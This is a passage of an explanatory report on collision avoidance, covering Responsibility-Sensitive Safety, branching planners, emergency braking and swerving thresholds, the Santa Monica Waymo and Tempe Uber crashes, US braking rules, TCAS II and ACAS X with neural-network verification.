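| Following car brakes at only 1 m/s², as on ice | 206 m |

The 0.3 s is not an extreme choice, since it appears among the sample parameters in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, with the same acceleration and braking values as in the worked example. Engineers who pick one worst case for all conditions have to choose something like the bottom row. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) makes this point by comparing an icy hill with a flat, dry road, and concludes that people are unlikely to want a vehicle built on a single worst case. It also warns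 that a change in the surroundings can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle has followed the rules.

If the engineers choose milder limits, the proof fails if someone exceeds them. For example, if the lead car in the worked example brakes at 10 m/s² rather than 8, it stops in 5 m less than the rule allows for, and in the worst case the following car hits it at 23 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the problem. A high value of B covers more cases but makes the car more defensive. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They argue that regulators should set the values, which any driver, human or robotic, would then be entitled to assume about others. The values could differ between robots and humans, and between dry, wet and icy roads. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical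 World* goes further and proposes dividing the operating conditions into many small, strictly bounded regions, each with its own proof. The car would then have to identify its region correctly, but it's hard to measure how slippery a road is before braking on it.

The reply seems right but incomplete. Every driver relies on assumptions like these, and outsiders can challenge a published number more easily than an assumption implicit in a neural network. But no regulation can stop a lead car from braking harder than B. When that happens, RSS can still identify who was responsible, but it can't prevent the collision.

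### Waiting for confirmation or planning for both outcomes

A forecast is useful only if it changes what the car does, and the timing of that change matters as much as the forecast. Zheng and colleagues divide planning methods into reactive and branching. A reactive planner follows its ordinary plan until it confirms a danger, then switches to a fallback such as hard braking. A branching planner prepares for several possible futures before it is clear which one will happen. Its plan begins with a shared section that is safe in all of them, then splits into a separate continuation for each.

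In one example, a car in the next lane of a motorway may or may not cut in. The reactive planner continues as before and makes a conservative stop once it detects the cut-in. The branching planner chooses a shared section that leaves room for both outcomes, and commits to one only when the other car's behaviour is clear.

Another of their examples is a pedestrian crossing that the driver can't see. Suppose a parked van hides the crossing until the car is 12 m away, and the car is travelling at 50 km/h with a latency of 0.2 s and braking at 8 m/s². A reactive planner detects no danger and keeps its speed. If someone is on the crossing, the car hits them at 24 km/h, as in the earlier example. Even if the planner responds flawlessly, the car has already passed the last point from which it could have stopped by the time there is anyone to detect.

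A branching planner plans for two futures, one where the crossing is clear and one where it is occupied. If it is occupied, the car has to stop within 12 m of the point where the view opens, which it can do from 44 km/h. The car therefore brakes gently to that speed, at 2 m/s², over the 10 m before that point. If the crossing turns out to be clear, the car accelerates again at the same rate, having lost only about a tenth of a second. The delay grows as the view shrinks. If the van hides the crossing until the car is 5 m away, the car has to slow to 27 km/h.

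The planner minimizes the weighted average of its objective function across all the branches, and the weights can come from a learned forecast. But it must keep the car safe in every branch, however small its weight. A 1% chance that someone is on the crossing hardly affects the average, yet the car must still be able to stop. The planner must also give identical commands in any two branches that the car can't yet tell apart. The car carries out only the first command, and then the planner recalculates the whole plan from new measurements.

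If the plan splits into branches before the uncertainty is resolved, the car may commit to the wrong one. If the plan never splits, a single sequence of commands has to suit both possible futures, so the car plans to stop at every blind crossing. Some methods calculate the last moment at which every branch is still safe and let the car wait until then to choose. At the crossing, the car can decide as soon as the view opens, so a more elaborate method would gain little.

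Branching plans are seriously limited by how many futures the software can consider. If each of ten nearby cars may cut in or stay in its lane, there are 1,024 combinations, so the software has to discard most of them and may discard the one that occurs. Zheng and colleagues report that recent planners for hidden road users run in tens of milliseconds, fast enough for driving, but only with a limited number of branches. The guarantee also covers only the futures in the plan. If no branch contains a child running out between two cars, the plan protects that child no better than a reactive one would.

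Reactive planning remains useful for the vehicle's own faults, such as a failed sensor, which often occur without warning. Zheng and colleagues expect future systems to combine a branching planner for the next few seconds with a reactive filter underneath it. A later section explains how such a filter takes control.

### The crash in Santa Monica

In the Santa Monica crash of 23 January 2026, a queue of cars hid the girl until she ran out, and the robotaxi braked from 17 mph but still hit her near its right headlight. The NTSB's preliminary report adds details that bear on what the car could have expected. The car had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school, at about 8:30 on a clear, dry morning, and turned left into the street with the queue.

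The girl got out through the right rear door of the last car, on the side facing away from the approaching robotaxi, then crossed through the gap in front of it. Her injuries were minor, and she did not need an ambulance.

People often confuse two details of the collision. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, says the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the school's camera and the robotaxi's own, describes vehicles waiting in a queue. The 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact, but the robotaxi was still in the school area, in an adjoining 25 mph school zone where its speed was legal.

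Whether the car reacted well is a separate question from whether it should already have been going slower. The evidence on its reaction favours Waymo, although most of it comes from Waymo. The company reported an impact speed of under 6 mph, while its model gives 14 mph for an attentive human driver. At under 6 mph, the car had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have had at 14 mph. A later section examines comparisons with modelled human drivers. The NTSB confirms the initial speed and the braking but gives no impact speed. The Robot Report noted that the figure for the human driver was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

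If Waymo's speeds are right and the car braked at a steady 8 m/s², it braked for about 0.6 s and 3.2 m before contact. With a latency of 0.2 s, the girl would have come into view less than 5 m ahead. No driver, human or automated, could have stopped from 17 mph in that distance at that braking rate.

The case for a lower speed holds regardless of how the car reacted. The car had just left the front of a school at drop-off time and was passing a row of stopped cars, so it needed to allow for a person it could not see. Extending present motion could not have helped, because that works only for people the software has already detected.

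How much slower depends on what the car must guarantee. The speed limit derived above for a child on the kerb also applies to a child behind a queue, if T is the time between her coming into view and entering the car's path. If the robotaxi passed the queue with 1 m to spare, it would have had to slow to 8 km/h (5 mph) to be certain of not hitting a child who ran out at 3 m/s. Few people would drive that slowly past every line of stationary traffic.

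Avoiding this particular collision would have taken much less, since 15 mph would have been slow enough on Waymo's figures. The girl came from the car's left and was nearly across when the right side of the car's front hit her, so she might have got clear if the car had arrived a fraction of a second later. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 would have added less than a second over 50 m of road. That seems a small delay near a school at that hour, so the car probably should have been going slower.

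Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, defends the car's speed. He told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have done much more harm (KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). The comparison with human drivers is fair, but it doesn't show whether the legal speed was also a careful one, which is what NHTSA is investigating.

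It is also unclear whether the car obeyed the speed limit. Newton argues in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that it was probably speeding moments earlier, inside the 15 mph zone. This is possible, but the published figures don't show it. A car that left the zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph before the girl appeared by accelerating gently, at less than 1 m/s². The car's speed record would show whether it was speeding in the zone, and NHTSA's investigation covers whether Waymo's cars obey posted limits around schools.

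Neither NTSB nor NHTSA had published a conclusion about the crash by early December 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing, with no probable cause determined. NHTSA opened another inquiry in November, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, but it concerns school buses (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones and sets speeds in them, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. It also requested video showing the car's planned path alongside the movements the car predicted for other road users. The video could show whether, before the girl appeared, the software had allowed for someone stepping out of the queue. Waymo has replied, but the answers are blank in the public copy of its response.

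## Deciding when to brake or swerve

Engineers turn each forecast that the car may hit somebody into a measure of urgency. They then set the levels of urgency at which the car warns, brakes or steers.

### Measures of urgency

Time to collision, the simplest measure, is the gap D divided by the closing speed v. The same value can mean different levels of danger at different speeds. A car one second away from a stationary obstacle can stop with moderate braking at 20 km/h but can't stop in time at 80 km/h. Time to collision also fails to detect tailgating. If two cars travel 10 m apart at the same speed, the value is infinite, even though the rear car is in danger as soon as the front one brakes.

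Required deceleration takes speed into account. It is the steady braking that would just prevent the collision. For a stationary obstacle,

required deceleration = v²/2D = v / (2 × time to collision)

At one second's distance, this gives 2.8 m/s² at 20 km/h and 11 m/s² at 80 km/h, which is more than an ordinary car's tyres can deliver. Setting the required deceleration equal to a, the hardest braking the car can manage, gives the last moment to brake, expressed as a time to collision:

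last moment to brake = v/2a

With a = 8 m/s², this is 0.87 s at 50 km/h and 1.39 s at 80 km/h. A real system has to act earlier by an amount equal to its latency.

### From warning to full braking

In a car with a driver, automatic braking usually comes in stages. The system warns first, because a driver who responds in time makes the other stages unnecessary. The time between the warning and the last moment to brake must be at least the driver's reaction time. If the reaction time is 1.5 s, a car at 50 km/h should warn about 2.4 s before the collision. If the driver does nothing, the system brakes partially, and then fully.

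Suppose the car starts braking at 4 m/s² when the collision is 1.4 s away, and switches to 8 m/s² after 0.4 s. By then it has lost only 6 km/h. If the pedestrian has stopped at the kerb, the system can release the brakes without much disturbance to the traffic behind. If the danger is still there, full braking stops the car almost 5 m short of the pedestrian. If the car had instead waited 0.4 s and then braked fully, it would stop less than 2 m short, so partial braking gains distance while the system confirms the threat.

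In a Volvo simulation reported by NTSB investigators, the system in a 2017 XC90 travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) toward a pedestrian would have warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and started braking automatically 1.4 s before. By the formula above, the last moment to brake at that speed is about 1.2 s before impact, so the system would have given the driver nearly all the available time to react before it intervened. A driverless car has no driver to warn and can start braking gently much earlier.

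### When a swerve needs less distance than a stop

To get round an obstacle, a car has to move sideways by some distance y before it arrives. If it accelerates sideways at a_y, it moves ½·a_y·t² in t seconds, which gives

last moment to steer = √(2y/a_y)

The forward speed doesn't appear in this formula, whereas the last moment to brake grows in proportion to speed. Above some speed, then, a car can still swerve when it is too late to stop. In distances, the two are equal when

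v²/2a = v·√(2y/a_y), so v = 2a·√(2y/a_y)

With a = 8 m/s², y = 1.5 m and a_y = 5 m/s², the crossover is at about 45 km/h.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to swerve 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 6.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 10.8 m |
| 80 km/h | 30.9 m | 17.2 m |
| 110 km/h | 58.4 m | 23.7 m |

The table makes swerving look better than it is. When the car has moved 1.5 m sideways, it is still travelling sideways at 3.9 m/s. Steering back with the same sideways acceleration takes another 1.5 m, so the car ends up 3 m from where it began, which is most of a lane. If it has only 1.5 m of room in total, it must start steering back halfway, and the crossover speed rises to 63 km/h. The formula also assumes that the sideways acceleration appears at once, while a real car first has to turn its wheels.

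Braking and steering share the grip of the same tyres. In the simplest model, the two accelerations combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(braking² + sideways²) ≤ total grip

If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, a car that brakes at 8 has no grip left for steering. One that swerves at 5 can still brake at 6.2, more than three quarters of its maximum. On a slippery road that halves both a and a_y, the crossover speed falls from 45 to 32 km/h. The software therefore needs an accurate estimate of the available grip, and a car that brakes or steers too hard for that grip in the middle of a swerve will slide.

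A swerve that comes slightly too late can also be much worse than late braking. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 12 m ahead, a car with a latency of 0.2 s hits the pedestrian at 24 km/h if it brakes. If it only steers, it has moved 1.1 m sideways by the time it reaches the pedestrian. That is enough to miss someone near the edge of its path, but if the car needed to move the full 1.5 m, it hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h.

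Swerving can endanger people who were not at risk before. Braking in the lane mostly endangers the traffic behind, whose drivers are supposed to keep their distance, but a car that leaves its lane may meet a cyclist or an oncoming lorry. According to the NTSB, an operator in Uber's test fleet struck a parked car after steering away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane. The software should therefore have good evidence that the space beside the car is empty before it swerves, and it has only a fraction of a second to get it.

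### A car that chooses between them

Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, built a test car that decides when to brake or swerve. To comply with regulation, it swerves only within its own lane, which removes much of the danger to others but allows a shift of only about a metre. They also limited how fast the car can turn, so that a human driver could regain control if the system malfunctioned.

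When the car's path and the pedestrian's predicted path lead to a collision, the software generates a set of possible manoeuvres. The swerves differ in how far they go and when they begin. It compares these with braking and with simply carrying on. For each option, it draws many possible pedestrian positions from the forecast and adds up, over the next few seconds,

risk = severity of a collision × share of the sampled positions in which car and pedestrian overlap

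Severity depends mainly on the car's kinetic energy, weighted by which part of the car makes contact. The car chooses the option with the lowest total. Each option takes about 1.1 ms to compute, and the team estimates that the car can compare about 120 swerves in each 200 ms planning cycle.

On the test track, the car drove at 13.8 m/s (50 km/h) while a dummy crossed at 1.67 m/s from behind an obstruction. With the obstruction 3.65 m from the road, the car had room to stop, and it avoided the collision by braking in 64.7% of runs. With the obstruction at 1.25 m, the car couldn't stop in time, and it avoided the collision by swerving in 88.2% of runs. These results don't show that swerving works better, because the set-ups were different, the percentages could come from as few as 17 runs each, and the dummy was on course for the car's front right corner, where a small shift is enough to avoid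 a collision. In the team's simulations, braking was usually the better choice when the pedestrian would have hit the middle of the car's front.

A fairer comparison comes from runs in which the car could only brake or only swerve, in a lane 3.5 m wide. Braking avoided more collisions when there was no obstruction or when the obstruction stood 2 m from the lane. Swerving did better at 1.5 m. At 1 m, only a single swerve succeeded. The dummy takes 0.3 s to walk half a metre, so swerving was the better choice only within a few tenths of a second. It is still useful then, because the car had no other way to avoid those collisions. Braking lowered the impact speed even when it failed to prevent a collision. Failed swerves turned frontal collisions into side ones, which Tolksdorf and colleagues count as a benefit, but they report impact points and speeds, not injuries.

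### Missed dangers and false activations

In another set of runs, the dummy passed just in front of the car but was not on course to touch it. The car still made an emergency manoeuvre in half of these runs. The team defends this by saying that avoiding collisions comes first, and few people would object to a car braking when someone crosses that close. In ordinary traffic, though, most scenes that resemble an emergency are much less dangerous than this one.

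One can write the choice as a comparison of costs. If p is the probability of a collision without intervention, the car should act when p times the cost of a missed collision exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false activation, or

p > cost of false activation / (cost of false activation + cost of missed collision)

If a missed collision is 99 times as bad as a false activation, the system should brake when the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. Even with this low threshold, it should not brake at every slight suspicion, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose that for each one, a car meets 100,000 harmless scenes that look a little like it. If the system brakes wrongly in just 0.1% of them, it makes 100 false activations, which together do about as much harm as the collision it prevents.

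Unneeded hard braking, which drivers call phantom braking, can cause a rear-end crash or throw an unbelted passenger forward, but the harm is hard to measure. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints about unexpected braking. The NTSB found that Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the fatal one in Tempe, and that another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of them. These figures are weak evidence about false activations because they don't separate crashes that followed needless braking from those that would have happened to any car.

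A system can also reduce false activations by waiting, for example to see whether a pedestrian stops at the kerb. But if a car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking only 0.1 s after the last moment at which it could have stopped in time, it hits the pedestrian at 17 km/h.

Tolksdorf and colleagues' software calculates risk only if a single predicted path leads to a collision. In simulation, its decisions improved when the researchers removed this check. A single path can miss a collision that shows up among many sampled positions, so a yes-or-no test early in the process may discard the doubtful cases that the risk calculation was meant to handle.

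The right threshold also depends on whether a driver is watching the road. A threshold that suits a car with an attentive driver relies on that driver to respond to many dangers, and in a car without one, nobody would respond to them.

### The US braking standard

US regulators have written one version of this trade into law. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 applies to new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires them to warn the driver and brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h (6 and 90 mph), and for a pedestrian between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph). The car must also pass track tests without touching the target. These are the tests with a vehicle ahead:

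| Vehicle ahead | Automatic braking alone | Driver also brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Braking at 0.3–0.5 g, 12–40 m ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

In the tests with driver braking, braking starts one second after the warning. The hardest case is probably a car 12 m ahead that brakes at 0.5 g from 80 km/h. Both cars start at the same speed, so the time to collision is infinite at first. But to avoid a collision, the car behind must be braking at 8 m/s² within about 1.4 s of when the lead car starts to brake, including detection time.

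The pedestrian tests use adult and child mannequins that cross from either side, stand in the car's path or walk along it, according to *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, a summary by the test equipment maker 4activeSystems. In the darkness tests, the surrounding light can be no brighter than 0.2 lux, about the level of a full moon, and the car has to rely on its headlights. The rules exclude testing in rain or fog, on wet roads, with dirty sensors or towards a low sun, so a car that passes may still fail in the conditions where its sensors work worst.

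Two tests cover false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles outside its path. In both, the system may not add 0.25 g or more of braking to whatever the driver applies. These tests catch two well-known mistakes, but they don't measure how often a car brakes for no reason in 100,000 km of traffic. A manufacturer that passes them still has to choose its own threshold for all other situations.

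Carmakers asked NHTSA to relax the standard by permitting contact at up to 10 km/h and by counting a test as passed if, for example, five runs out of seven succeeded. NHTSA (2024) refused both requests. A car braking at 8 m/s² that hits at 10 km/h needs only another half metre to stop, and braking about 0.02 s earlier from 80 km/h would provide it. The trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, pointed to much larger differences, of at least 0.15 s, in when tested cars began to brake, so the industry's argument about variation between runs is reasonable. NHTSA replied that the law lets it set standards that force technology to improve. One 2023 model, which cost less than the average car, had avoided contact in every scenario, though not in every run of the hardest one. Between the 2023 and 2024 model years, the share of cars that avoided a stationary target in every run at 70 km/h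 rose from 10% to 56%.

The agency has since become less confident. On 24 November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline for most manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speeds and in low light. The agency also requested data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. The extension is only a proposal, despite the announcement's title, and is open for comment for 60 days after publication, so the 2029 deadline still stood in early December.

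The standard also faces a lawsuit, which the Alliance filed in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month at the government's request, and it was still on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The Alliance's president had said that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

Safety campaigners consider the delay dangerous. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called it unnecessary, and especially odd while the government is speeding up approval of driverless cars that rely on automatic braking (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). When NHTSA issued the rule in 2024, it projected that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

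IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that twenty manufacturers have now met a voluntary commitment to fit automatic braking to nearly all US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The dispute is about how well it must work, especially at high speed and in the dark, and most new cars will have it however that is settled.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 s before impact and kept detecting her until the car hit her. The table follows the NTSB's record. Its last column, calculated from the recorded speeds, shows the steady braking that would have stopped the car before it reached her, ignoring latency.

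| Time before impact | Software's label | Predicted movement | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Along the next lane, or stationary | 2.6–3.8 m/s² |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | 6.8 m/s² |
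| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path | 8.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path | Over 40 m/s² |

At 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer round the woman. By 1.2 s, she had moved too far for the car to do so, and the software classified the situation as an emergency for the first time. It then withheld braking for one second. At 0.2 s, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 s before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

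Bad prediction wasted the first 4.4 s. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, and without them it could not detect that she was moving. It treated unknown objects as stationary. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough, it predicted that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It was not designed to account for people who cross the road away from a crossing, and it never labelled her a pedestrian. For about three of those seconds, braking at half power would have stopped the car in time.

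Uber deliberately added the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that its unfinished software would respond to false alarms with extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

Removing the delay alone would have changed little. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, braking could build up by no more than 5 m/s² per second. The car was about 22 m away when suppression began. If it had started braking immediately within these limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the brakes would not have reached full force in time. If braking had built up at 20 m/s² per second, the limit Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been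 about 23 mph.

Even after the delay, the software braked hard only if that would prevent the collision. If hard braking would only reduce the severity of the impact, the car slowed gently and relied on the operator to do anything more. The car therefore braked least when a person was most certain to be hit. This seems the hardest of Uber's choices to defend, because the software had already had an extra second to rule out a false alarm.

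Uber had also switched off Volvo's warning and emergency braking while its software drove. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two systems' commands. Volvo's system was a better defence than Uber's. In Volvo's simulation, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, mostly because slowing the car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace, so its system might have avoided fewer collisions in reality.

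All this left the operator as the main protection, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had set its thresholds as if an attentive operator would always be ready to act, but it had not made sure of this. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective supervision of operators among the contributing causes.

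Uber removed the suppression before it resumed testing in December 2018. It also allowed hard braking to reduce an impact, kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. The company told investigators that false alarms had not increased, but it was then driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which is a mild test. It also replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new software, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Braking at less than 3 m/s² would have stopped the car in that distance, so it would not have needed an emergency manoeuvre.

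## Avoiding other aircraft

Airliners rarely come close enough to each other to need an emergency manoeuvre, because several layers of protection have to fail first. Published routes keep most streams of traffic apart, and air traffic controllers keep individual aircraft at least a minimum distance apart. Near Reagan National Airport in Washington, that minimum is 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically between an airliner and a helicopter, according to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). A controller can instead use visual separation, which has no minimum distance, if one pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for staying clear of it.

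Avoiding other aircraft relies on pilots seeing them, which is weak protection. According to a model of daylight traffic spotting cited by the NTSB, at a closing speed of 120 knots, the chance that a pilot has seen the other aircraft doesn't reach 85% until 12 seconds before the collision, when the two are about 740 m apart. In field trials, a traffic alert made pilots' searches eight times as effective.

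The last layer is onboard equipment that works independently of air traffic controllers. Most large airliners carry TCAS II, the version of TCAS that can issue instructions to climb or descend, as it did near Burbank.

### TCAS II step by step

TCAS II interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and gets each one's distance and altitude from the replies. A directional antenna gives a bearing, but it is too rough to show which way the other aircraft is heading. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

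TCAS uses successive replies to calculate how fast the distance between two aircraft is shrinking. Dividing the distance by that speed gives the approximate time to closest approach, the same calculation as a car's time to collision. Time alone gives too little margin when the aircraft converge slowly. At a closing speed of 30 knots, they are only 310 m apart when 20 seconds remain, and a slight turn would use up that distance. TCAS therefore also applies a distance limit. Close to the ground, it warns at 20 seconds or 0.3 nautical miles, whichever comes first. At 30 knots, the distance limit triggers the warning 36 seconds ahead. TCAS makes a similar check on altitude, so that it ignores traffic passing far above or below.

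The first alarm is a traffic advisory, which in cruise typically comes about 40 seconds before closest approach. A voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and the crew looks for the other aircraft, but pilots must not manoeuvre on this warning alone. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory follows about 25 seconds before closest approach, ordering the crew to climb, descend, level off or hold a vertical speed. TCAS II never orders a turn, because its bearing measurements are too imprecise.

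To choose between climbing and descending, TCAS predicts how far apart the aircraft would pass in each case, assuming that the pilot responds within five seconds. Suppose TCAS issues the order 25 seconds before the aircraft would pass, and the pilot then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. In the remaining 20 seconds, the aircraft gains a little under 500 feet. If the other aircraft descends at the same rate, they pass almost 1,000 feet apart. If it also climbs at that rate, the vertical separation doesn't increase.

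Two aircraft with TCAS II coordinate their orders. The first unit to choose a direction transmits its choice, and the other must choose the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address changes its order. TCAS keeps recalculating, and can strengthen or reverse an order if the other aircraft maneuvers unexpectedly. Pilots should respond to such a change within two and a half seconds. When the aircraft are moving apart, TCAS announces "Clear of conflict" and the crew returns to its cleared route.

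Coordination works only if both crews obey their orders, even when a controller tells them otherwise. In the Überlingen collision of 2002, described in a later section, one crew did not obey. Orders are uncommon, at about one per 1,000 flight hours on short- and medium-haul aircraft. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, found in 2017 that pilots followed about a quarter of them inaccurately.

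Many orders are also unnecessary. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second and its crew plans to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. At 1,250 feet below, it is five seconds from levelling off, but TCAS has no information about this plan. It calculates that the climbing aircraft will reach the other's height in 25 seconds and may order a manoeuvre. Engineers have refined the rules to reduce such alerts, but the NTSB notes that they persist.

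### Calculating the rules instead of writing them

The ACAS X family is meant to succeed TCAS. Its designers describe collision avoidance as a Markov decision process and have a computer calculate the best alerting rule for every situation, rather than writing the rules by hand. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes the result as a set of large numeric tables.

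A Markov decision process has four parts. The states describe the encounter, for example the height difference, both vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the last order given. The actions are the possible orders, including no order. For each state and action, a model gives the probabilities of the next state. The fourth part is a set of penalties, very large for a collision and small for giving, strengthening or reversing an order.

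The best action is the one with the lowest expected total cost:

cost of an action = its immediate cost + sum over next states of (probability × lowest cost from that state)

The last term requires the costs of later states, so the computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where it already has them, and works backwards. It runs this calculation, called dynamic programming, once on the ground, and the aircraft only has to look up the answer.

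This example, with invented numbers, shows how the penalty assigned to an alert affects its timing. Another aircraft is climbing towards yours and is 40 seconds away. In every 10 seconds there is a 50% chance that it levels off and the danger ends. If it never levels off and no alert orders you to avoid it, you collide, which carries a penalty of 1,000. An alert usually prevents the collision, but later alerts fail more often. The failure rate is 0.1% at 40 seconds, 0.2% at 30, 1% at 20 and 20% at 10.

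| Time left | Order (alert cost 2) | Wait (alert cost 2) | Order (alert cost 20) | Wait (alert cost 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 202 | 500 | 220 | 500 |
| 20 s | 12 | 101 | 30 | 110 |
| 30 s | 4 | 6 | 22 | 15 |
| 40 s | 3 | 2 | 21 | 7.5 |

With 10 seconds left and an alert cost of 2, ordering a manoeuvre costs 2 plus 20% of 1,000, or 202. Waiting costs half of 1,000, or 500, so ordering is better. With 20 seconds left, waiting costs half of 202, or 101, because the chance of still being in danger 10 seconds later is 50%. The other rows follow in the same way.

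If the penalty for an alert is 2, the system waits at 40 seconds and gives the order at 30. If the penalty is 20, it also waits at 30 seconds and gives the order at 20. In 1,000 such encounters, the system with the lower penalty gives 500 orders, and one collision still happens. Raising the penalty to 20 halves the number of orders but increases collisions to 2.5. With no orders, about 63 of the encounters would end in a collision, so most of the orders are unnecessary at either penalty.

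The aircraft's measurements are uncertain, so its exact state is unknown. ACAS X therefore weights the costs for each plausible state by that state's probability. It also uses ADS-B broadcasts and checks them against transponder replies.

Setting the penalty for alerts still involves a tradeoff between safety and needless orders, but a better model can increase safety while reducing needless orders. FAA simulation studies cited by the NTSB found that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65% compared with existing equipment. The standard for ACAS Xa dates from 2018, but no airline was using the system by January 2026. European regulators accepted it only in March 2025, and no US rule requires airlines to replace TCAS.

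### Compressing the table for drones

ACAS Xu is the version for larger uncrewed aircraft. The early version that researchers have studied gives one of five instructions: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A drone flying at 60 m/s that makes a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves about 150 m sideways in 10 seconds and 570 m in 20, so early instructions are much more effective. A related version for small drones, ACAS sXu, can use data from ground sensors and covers encounters with both drones and crewed aircraft.

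*Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists the seven inputs to the ACAS Xu table: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until the two are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous order. Every extra input multiplies the number of entries, and the table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of five previous orders and nine time values. Together the networks need about 3 MB, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

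The networks only approximate the table, though, and nobody can test every possible encounter. This made them a standard test case for formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program behaves correctly for every input in a given range.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced one such method. Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Fixing which units output zero makes the network a linear formula, which is easy to check. But there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so *Reluplex* considers a unit's two cases separately only when the proof requires it. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) moves between neighboring regions of inputs where the network is linear, and reports whether each network satisfies or violates a property. A typical property is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict"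 when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching.

Such proofs cover only part of the problem. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions of possible inputs, but 52 of them rule out only particular wrong answers. Each proof also covers only a single decision. A network could keep switching the drone between left and right turns every second until it collided, even if each order looked reasonable on its own. To rule this out, a proof has to include how the aircraft move between decisions.

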